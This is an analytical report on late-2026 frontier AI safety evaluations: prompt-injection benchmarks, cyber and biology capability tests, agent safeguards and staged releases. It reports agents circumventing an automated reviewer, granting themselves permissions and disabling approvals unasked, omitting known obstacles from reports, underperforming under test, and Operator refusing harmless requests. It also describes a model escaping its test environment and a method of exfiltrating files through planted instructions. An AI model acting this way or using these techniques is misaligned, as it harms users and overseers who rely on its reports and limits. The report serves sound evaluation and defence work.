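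GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the 2025 human contest, after correcting for one result that the automatic grader had marked wrongly. On contest attacks from early 2026, Anthropic found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time at the first attempt and 20.0% within fifteen attempts. The perfect score on the 2025 attacks was a poor predictor of how the model would handle the 2026 ones, although the comparison isn't exact because the scenarios were different and the later set included computer use.

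A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It will presumably retire the current one for the same reason.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's Boris Cherny was a little more careful, calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Seven months earlier, OpenAI had said that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

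The evidence for optimism is good. The attacks came from professionals, and Anthropic kept the test environments out of training and chose ones where the agent always saw the attack. A program checked whether the harmful action had taken place, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Opus 5 also improved greatly without safeguards.

Willison (2026) describes an informal contest in which people emailed an agent running Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. The agent's instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. In most graphical scenarios, attacks on the same model succeeded within 200 attempts. The contest also suggests that an agent with a narrow job and clear rules is much easier to defend than one that works with a whole screen, although the two groups of attackers may also have differed in skill.

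But the zero is mainly due to auto mode. Mythos 5, which failed on 29.7% of attempts by itself, also scored 0 out of 129 with auto mode on, and Opus 4.8 let through a single attempt. A business that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume it will get the same result. Auto mode is optional even in Anthropic's own Cowork product. Users who leave it off still have the probes, but Anthropic tested only the model without safeguards and the strongest configuration, so these users' risk lies somewhere between 3.70% and zero.

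Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Real web pages are also more varied than the 129 test environments, and the published description doesn't mention red teamers adapting their attacks to auto mode. Someone who knew what the probes detect and which actions the classifier blocks might find a gap that these attacks missed.

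Preventing attacks is further from solved for agents that control a whole computer than for browser agents. Attacks succeeded in one of 14 scenarios in every configuration of Opus 5, with or without safeguards. With so few scenarios, the true share of similar ones that an attacker could break might be anywhere from almost none to about a third. A browser agent's safeguards can focus on pages and forms, but a computer-use agent may move between a browser, a mail program and a folder of scanned documents, any of which could contain the attacker's instructions.

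Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this as when the instructions are in text that users paste into the conversation, so the weakness has little to do with browsers. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the changes since Opus 5.

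If Maria pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a polite reply, the email reaches the model as part of her own message. The probes that Anthropic describes inspect what tools return, so they wouldn't inspect this email. The model has to tell from the wording alone where Maria's request ends and the email begins, and it could mistake the supplier's instructions for hers. Training a model to distrust tool results and follow its user closely may make this mistake more likely, although Anthropic's results don't establish the cause.

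"Nearly solved" reasonably describes known kinds of attack on Anthropic's browser products when auto mode is on. It doesn't describe computer use, where attacks still succeed in one scenario with the safeguards running, or pasted text, where a newer model resists attacks less well than an older one. On the one benchmark that compares companies, attackers given fifteen attempts still succeeded about one time in six against the strongest non-Claude model on the smaller set.

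## How much could the model help someone who means harm?

With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts during a British government test. It also scores far above most virologists at working out why an experiment failed. Ordinary users get much less of this ability while the safeguards are on. The danger from a malicious user depends on both what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards let through, and testers mostly measure the two separately.

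### One model, two very different scores

OpenAI tested its models on security tasks with the standard safeguards and again with Daybreak Blue, the less restricted access it gives to vetted defenders. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, according to OpenAI.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
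| Proving that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for defenders | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is more capable of carrying out attacks than Sol, but it gives members of the public slightly less help. Even the results from vetted access may understate what Astra can do, because Daybreak Blue keeps some restrictions. With that access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

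A criminal would try to get around a refusal, so OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The system's classifiers would still check the remaining 8.5%.

A convoluted prompt that gets past a model's refusal can also make the model worse at the task. OpenAI therefore judges a cyber jailbreak first by how much forbidden help it unlocks, then by how well the jailbroken model still writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). This combined test comes closest to measuring the capability an attacker would have. The four private organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, and known jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that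 got help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

### What "Critical" means in computer security

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in computer security if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in many hardened critical systems without human help. A hardened system is one deliberately made difficult to break into. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

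OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns full marks for a flaw if it manages to run its own code in any of five attempts. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled.

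OpenAI then built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two zero-days. In another test, on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. It could search the web and use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a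 hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, the outside security lab, got a more mixed result on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the success rates down by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

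Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. More importantly, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind OpenAI's definition concerns. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and a lot of time, which may explain some of the difference in results.

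The public evidence for the first condition therefore depends heavily on one browser and one operating system, which falls short of "many" critical systems. OpenAI's decision still seems right to me as a precaution, because a developer that waited for successful attacks on many critical systems would be choosing its safeguards too late.

### The Zero Energy test

The best test of the second condition was Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results on 1 December 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

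Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, and AISI gave it that goal and nothing else. These are the results that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported:

| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
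|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

AISI ran the test under conditions that helped the models. It switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes a mistake in the router's settings that let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore weak evidence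 about whether the models could have got through the outer defences.

The missing security team probably matters most, because a typical run lasted 15 hours, which would have given an alert team a fair chance to notice and stop the intruder. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that didn't work in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.

Other differences from a real company could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. But it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, which are often how intruders get in. AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

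GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same machines with the same weaknesses. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That is a reasonable reading of the second condition, since the models carried out a whole attack from a single goal and devised new techniques along the way. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

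### Why a virology test includes photographs

A failed laboratory experiment often leaves something to look at, such as a dish of cells or a microscope image. A novice usually doesn't know which details matter and so can't describe it well, but a model that can read a photograph removes the need for a good description. This matters because OpenAI thinks practical troubleshooting is one of the main obstacles to a novice making a known biological weapon.

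SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions, with no credit for partly correct selections. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. When 36 experts took the test, they averaged 22.1%.

That low average doesn't mean the experts knew little. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *q*⁶, so an average of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 61% to about 92%. The model's lead over the experts is real, but it would look smaller if each statement were marked separately.

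SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for the model, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and places Claude Opus 5.5 near it at the top of the chart. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting clues in the wording, so shortcuts probably don't explain its result. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability.

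SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, so they overstate how much help a user facing the full safeguards would get.

### High in biology, but below Critical

OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model reaches its High level in biology, where it could help a novice make a known threat. It compares each score with an expert benchmark. For GPT-6 Astra, the results were:

| Test | Expert benchmark | Plain score | Refusals counted as correct |
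|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four benchmarks, one of them only if refusals counted as correct. It failed the one on published methods, which is surprising because a model is most likely to have read about those. Evidently, a model can beat experts on one kind of laboratory question and not on another. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High. A written test can't show whether a novice would carry out the advice competently, and OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

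The Critical level concerns help for experts who want to create something new, or a model that could do all the work itself. Astra scored below OpenAI's preliminary thresholds on all four current tests for this level. It came closest on a test where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On another, even a version without trained refusals scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says it is hard to know where to set these thresholds, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

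For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added an exercise in which two pandemic scientists tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version without biological safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. The scientists deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate people who start with little knowledge, so the result is reassuring about that group. It is less reassuring about the Critical level, which partly concerns experts, because they could steer the model towards a promising idea and recognise it.

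OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, not Critical. Mowshowitz leans towards agreeing but isn't confident, partly because a model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* addresses the same possibility in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

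### How many refusals must an attacker get past?

SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99%.

In one test, an agent must get around the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA to order. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% without safeguards. Every version with the full safeguards refused every request, although an early version relied almost entirely on its classifiers to do so.

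OpenAI argues that a single dangerous answer matters less than it seems, because making a biological weapon would require tailored help at many steps. The strength of this argument depends on how many times an attacker can retry. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten different questions, and each attempt gets past the safeguards 17.1% of the time, as in SecureBio's test. With *k* attempts per question, the chance of getting all ten answers is (1 − 0.829ᵏ)¹⁰, which is about 0.7% for five attempts and 79% for twenty. Banning accounts quickly could therefore matter as much as refusing more often.

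The attacker's real odds could be lower than this, because some answers that get through contain little of use, as SecureBio found when it tested Sol. They could also be higher, because the calculation treats every attempt as independent. A universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, would help with all ten questions once the attacker had found it, which is why OpenAI concentrates its searches on universal jailbreaks.

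### Agents that spy, defraud or spread propaganda

Anthropic tests whether Claude will operate a computer for someone who wants to carry out surveillance, fraud or an influence campaign. These tests differ from the ones on hacking and virology because the individual steps take little skill. Nearly anyone can copy names from public posts into a spreadsheet or write a misleading comment. An agent helps by repeating these steps thousands of times, so the main question is whether the model will comply.

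Among the models Anthropic compared, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most with legitimate security work. These results may well have the same cause. A defender checking a company's systems and an attacker looking for a way in can send nearly identical requests, and a model that complies when intent is unclear will help more of both. In SecureBio's biology results, by contrast, Astra refused more harmful requests than Sol and also more harmless ones.

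Whether the permissive choice is a mistake depends on how rare malicious requests are and how much damage each could do. If 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, a stricter model whose refusal rate is ten percentage points higher for malicious requests and three points higher for the rest would refuse 10 more malicious requests and nearly 3,000 more legitimate ones. That tradeoff looks bad if the malicious requests are for petty scams, but preventing one attack on a power grid could justify all the inconvenience to legitimate users.

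OpenAI reports that its agent Astra handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than its agent Sol. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether Astra is stricter than Opus 5.5.

### Do real attackers need new flaws?

Security specialists disagree about what high hacking scores mean for ordinary crime. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that most criminals don't need zero-days, because years-old flaws still let them into plenty of systems. He accepted that attackers were using AI to write better phishing messages, clone websites and run parts of their attacks. But he had seen little evidence that they were routinely using it to create zero-days, and no increase in the use of zero-days overall.

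Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which introduced the index that Sanabria was reviewing, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that testing a model by itself "materially understates the risk", because attackers combine models with tools and with software that lets the models act independently. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cyber defence and so has a commercial interest in alarm, but its point about tools is sound. AISI likewise expected better tools to improve its results.

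Booz Allen also points to real incidents. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an AI model being tested found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. This shows that such attacks can work outside a simulation, but not that criminals are carrying them out, since the agents were running one of OpenAI's security tests and no malicious user was involved. OpenAI says its later checks suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

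The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. A criminal who will take money from anyone can skip the well-defended companies, so a model that breaks hardened systems helps him little, but a government that wants one particular company's research can't choose an easier target. OpenAI's worst cases are of this second kind, and include a major intrusion into the financial system and an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software. The fact that everyday criminals don't use zero-days is weak evidence about either case.

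Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to carry out an entire attack. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out most of an attack for $168, on an unmonitored network and with the model's safeguards turned off. His argument now depends more on whether criminals can get a model that capable without safeguards than on whether one exists.

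## What limits were put on agents, and do they reduce harm?

Since 2025, developers have limited what computer-use agents may do without asking, where they may work unattended and where they may send data. The best-measured limit requires the agent to ask the user before taking consequential actions. In OpenAI's tests, this rule more than halved the rate of unintended outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, which was already more careful.

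### Asking before acting

OpenAI tested Operator on 100 likely user tasks, such as shopping and managing email, before adding safeguards. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes that caused at least some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. In the other five, which were potentially serious or hard to reverse, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, set a medicine reminder for the wrong date, ordered the wrong food and twice removed the labels from a batch of emails.

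OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took another action with outside effects. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, a figure known as confirmation recall. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% six months later. OpenAI said the later score was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures weren't real.

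If an agent has a 92% chance of asking before each action that needs approval, it has about a 57% chance of skipping at least one confirmation in a long task with ten such actions. Which ones it skips therefore matters a lot. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages, so most of the confirmations it skipped were for less serious actions.

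OpenAI estimated that having Operator ask users for confirmation cut the risk from its mistakes by about 90%. The share of harm prevented is the share of harmful actions the agent asks about, multiplied by the share of those that users stop. When the agent asks about 92% of harmful actions, a 90% reduction requires users to stop nearly all of those. If they stopped half, the reduction would be 46%. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its estimate, and neither of its 2025 system cards measured how carefully users read the confirmation requests.

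In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator was checking a Gmail account and found a prompt injection, an email with a link to a survey. It told the user that they had sent the email and had asked it to complete the survey, then asked whether to proceed. OpenAI counted this as a successful defence because the agent stopped. But someone in a hurry might well have said yes, because Operator presented the survey as something the user had already requested.

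### Watch mode and refused tasks

Mistakes do more harm on some websites than on others. OpenAI worried that Operator might accidentally share sensitive information while using someone's email, so it added watch mode, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

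Watch mode covers the steps between confirmations, where an agent might type an address into the wrong form. However, it can only establish that the user is present, and someone can keep a page open without following what the agent does. OpenAI published no figures on how many mistakes or attacks users stopped this way.

OpenAI considered some tasks too risky even with supervision. It trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, stock trades and other high-stakes decisions, and the model refused 94% of such tasks in a synthetic test. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for a later version based on o3. A transfer that the model failed to refuse would normally still have needed the user's approval.

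OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious, which also led it to refuse harmless requests. In one test, it accepted only 55% of them, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. People who wanted help with everyday errands would probably have found this annoying.

### A monitor for planted instructions

Prompt injections succeeded in 47% of OpenAI's scenarios when Operator had only a warning in its instructions, and in nearly a quarter after training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning. It also added a prompt injection monitor, a second model that checks the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a suspected attack. The monitor caught the truly concerning case.

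The monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts in a test. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. At that rate, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. If only one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for each real one, and many would probably learn to dismiss the warning.

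After discoveries from one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Being able to update the monitor that quickly is an advantage over retraining the agent. But its recall against attacks its developers haven't yet seen is probably closer to 79% than 99%.

### Fewer ways to send data out

ChatGPT agent had access to more tools at once than Operator, so a successful prompt injection could do more damage. In tests based on red teaming, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time. It resisted only 67% of attacks that told it to find private data and send it out, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. These tests covered the model alone, without its other protections.

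OpenAI restricted the terminal to GET requests, which retrieve data from a server, and allowed them only for images, certain datasets and associated information. Allowing only GET requests blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent could still send data out by including it in the web address it requests. Limiting which sites the terminal can reach therefore matters at least as much as limiting the type of request.

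OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, to keep attackers from extracting what it had stored about the user. Because the agent can't read those memories, it can't leak them even if the model, the monitor and the user all miss an attack. However, users have to repeat their preferences to the agent.

An agent that can connect only to approved domains can still leak files. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work released in January 2026, had this restriction by default. Two days after the launch, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the security company Prompt Armor had extracted files anyway. The approved domains included Anthropic's own developer service. Planted instructions gave the agent the attacker's key to that service and told it to use the key to upload the user's files, so the data went to an approved address but into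 the attacker's account.

### Which limits remain in late 2026?

Confirmations are still in use. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement for businesses, lists them among the safeguards in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's agents for office work and programming. Administrators can also restrict an agent to approved websites and desktop applications, and control uploads and downloads. These controls resemble the terminal restrictions of 2025, but the customer decides how strict they are. The announcement doesn't mention watch mode.

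Both products also have automated review, in which a second model checks certain actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. The reviewer tells the agent not to try anything similar, and the protection is weaker if the agent tries anyway. When OpenAI tested this at maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI now also monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public products for signs that the model is acting against its user's wishes.

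Watch mode, which pauses an agent when its user looks away, would be a poor fit for dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in late September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and is meant to work while its user does something else. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and revised it after red teamers found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. The changes fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask permission.

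Long-running agents can also treat permission for one task as permission for the next. Confirmations are less suited to this problem, because an agent that wrongly believes it already has permission has no obvious reason to ask again. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with changing permissions, often without announcing the changes. OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. There were no severe violations.

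Anthropic relies more on containment. Cowork launched inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one), with access only to the folders its user had chosen. Its optional auto mode now also blocks dangerous actions. In December 2025, Google announced similar limits for the agent in its Chrome browser. It requests the user's confirmation before making purchases or payments or sending messages, and a second model checks its planned actions against the user's request.

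### What the confirmation policy did for Sol and Astra

The GPT-6 Astra system card has the best evidence on whether confirmations work. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, files looked alike and permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy in its instructions.

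| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
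| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57%, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models improved by similar proportions. Astra's rate fell by only 12%. Astra did much better without the policy than Sol did with it, so on these tasks the choice of model mattered more than the rule about asking.

Astra's small improvement could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of runs, but a drop from 3.4% to 3.0% would be statistically significant at the 95% level only with about 15,000 independent runs in each condition. The rise in data exfiltration from 4.3% to 4.5% is even weaker evidence that the policy made leaks worse. Sol's overall improvement would be clear with a few hundred runs.

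A likely reason for the difference is that Astra had already learned much of what the policy requires. OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow confirmation policies, so it may stop and ask even when its instructions contain no such policy. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of giving Astra the written rules. It doesn't show what would happen if Astra never asked for approval, so the 0.4-point difference is not a good reason to remove confirmations from a product.

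The remaining errors may also be ones that confirmations rarely catch. A purchase has an obvious final step at which the agent can stop, and Sol's unauthorised transactions fell by about four-fifths. Leaks can be harder to spot. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send a customer the latest price list, and her folder contains both a public list and an internal one showing profit margins. The assistant picks the internal list and asks, "Shall I send the price list to the customer?" Maria says yes. The assistant has followed the policy but still leaked the margins, because neither of them noticed the mistake. A model that recognised the file as confidential would probably not have chosen it.

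Confirmations therefore become less worthwhile as models improve, at least when they apply to every kind of action. In 1,000 test runs, the policy would have prevented about 108 unintended outcomes with Sol and about 4 with Astra. If both models interrupted their users equally often, preventing one outcome would take 27 times as many interruptions with Astra as with Sol. A developer could reasonably have the agent ask less often about routine actions but keep asking about payments, where Astra's rate still fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Limiting which files the agent can open would probably reduce leaks more than confirmations would.

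OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so an ordinary user should see far fewer problems than the percentages suggest. In its announcement for businesses, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on its hardest business scenarios, and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The reduction from Sol to Astra without the policy works out to 82% from the figures in the table, so the 89% seems to come from a different version of the test.

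### Slower agents and unread approvals

Waiting for approval can cancel out much of the time an agent saves. OpenAI's general launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of a computer-use benchmark, compared with 75 for Sol. If Astra stopped three times during such a task and its user took ten minutes to notice each question, the task would take about 70 minutes, nearly as long as with Sol.

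Frequent permission prompts also tempt people to approve actions without reading the prompts, or to turn the prompts off. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, admits that he habitually runs Anthropic's programming agent with its prompts disabled, although he knows that a malicious injection could cause havoc. One expert's habit is weak evidence about other users. But he has warned about prompt injection for years, so people who worry less about it may well disable the prompts too.

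Agents can also turn off requests for approval. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal programming work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions without asking. Such cases were rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra at this level of severity or higher in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

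Even a careful user can only judge what the agent reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent asks for permission to publish a spreadsheet and doesn't mention that half the figures failed to load, the user won't learn this by reading the request closely.

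### Should users have to spot attacks?

When Anthropic launched Cowork, its help page advised people to keep the agent away from sensitive files, limit it to websites they trusted, and watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Anthropic had also warned that the agent could delete local files if instructed to, and advised users to give very clear guidance about sensitive work. Willison objected that it wasn't fair to expect people who aren't programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. The newsletter article *Cowork* similarly described a tension between the product's intended audience and its security requirements.

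Willison's objection seems right. In Prompt Armor's attack, a user who checked where the data was going would have seen Anthropic's own address. The attacks that hijacked every model in Gray Swan's contest also had to go unnoticed by the user. Attackers can practise on an agent until nothing looks wrong, and the user may see the attack only once, while busy with other work.

In the announcement Willison was reviewing, Anthropic said it had built "sophisticated defenses" but that securing agents was still an active area of development across the industry. It recommended precautions, particularly while people were learning how the product worked. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said one defence is to summarise web content for the agent to reduce the risk from instructions hidden in it. Willison credited the company with being honest that it couldn't guarantee safety. He and Anthropic disagree mainly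 about how much of the remaining risk users should have to manage.

Anthropic's advice is more reasonable where it asks users to make a decision in advance. Most people can decide not to share a folder of tax records without knowing how to recognise an attack. Watching a working agent for signs of hijacking takes constant attention and technical knowledge, and the user may notice only after the data has leaked.

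OpenAI also passed some responsibility to developers. When it released Operator's underlying model for use in other companies' software in March 2025, it warned that "careful developer oversight remains essential". Those companies could change the model's instructions and run it outside a browser, where a hijacked agent could do more damage. OpenAI supplied checks for prompt injection and a ready-made isolated environment, but it could only encourage developers to use the environment and review the agent's actions.

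Developers have since shifted more of the checking from users to software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes combining model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, none of which requires the user to detect an attack. Anthropic's auto mode also shifts checking to software, and making it the default in Cowork would address more of Willison's objection than a better-written warning would.

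## How do the findings decide who gets a model, and when?

A bad test result rarely stops a release permanently. The developer usually gives the model or feature to a small group first, or releases it to everyone with some abilities blocked and lets vetted users apply for access to those. Until 2025 these restrictions mostly covered features, such as reading images, speaking or controlling a browser, but in 2026 they mostly covered subject areas, especially computer security. The finding behind a restriction is often well documented, but the length of the delay is harder to explain because cost, computing capacity and competition also affect when a model comes out.

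### Pictures, voices and browsers

GPT-4 could already read images when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but only Be My Eyes could offer this feature to its users. OpenAI made image input available to paying ChatGPT users in September, after adding defences against face recognition and jailbreaks in images.

By OpenAI's own account, safety findings explain only part of the four-month wait for GPT-4o's new voice mode. In May 2024, OpenAI released the model's text and image functions but held back the voice mode, saying that audio brought new risks and that it still had to work on safety, infrastructure and ease of use. In June it postponed the first voice trial by a month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content and partly to prepare its servers for millions of live conversations. A small group of subscribers got the voice mode at the end of July, with preset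 voices and the classifier that detects imitations of the user's voice. Most other subscribers got it in September.

Anthropic widened access to its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, as planted instructions succeeded less often in tests. In August 2025 it released the agent as a research preview to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan. In 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, planted instructions had succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic said it wanted to learn from real use and get the rate much closer to zero before a wider release. In November it reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards and opened the agent to all Max subscribers. It extended access to other paying customers in December.

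Anthropic had changed the test in the meantime, so the drop from 11.2% to 1.4% isn't an exact measure of improvement. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer successful attacks. If each of *N* users meets *a* attacks and a share *s* succeed, the total is *N* × *a* × *s*. Between August and November *s* fell about eightfold, so with *a* unchanged, the total would have been higher than in August once the extension had more than about 8,000 users. Starting with a small group limits the damage while the rate is high, but to keep total harm constant, a developer has to reduce the rate in proportion to the growth in users.

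### One model, two names

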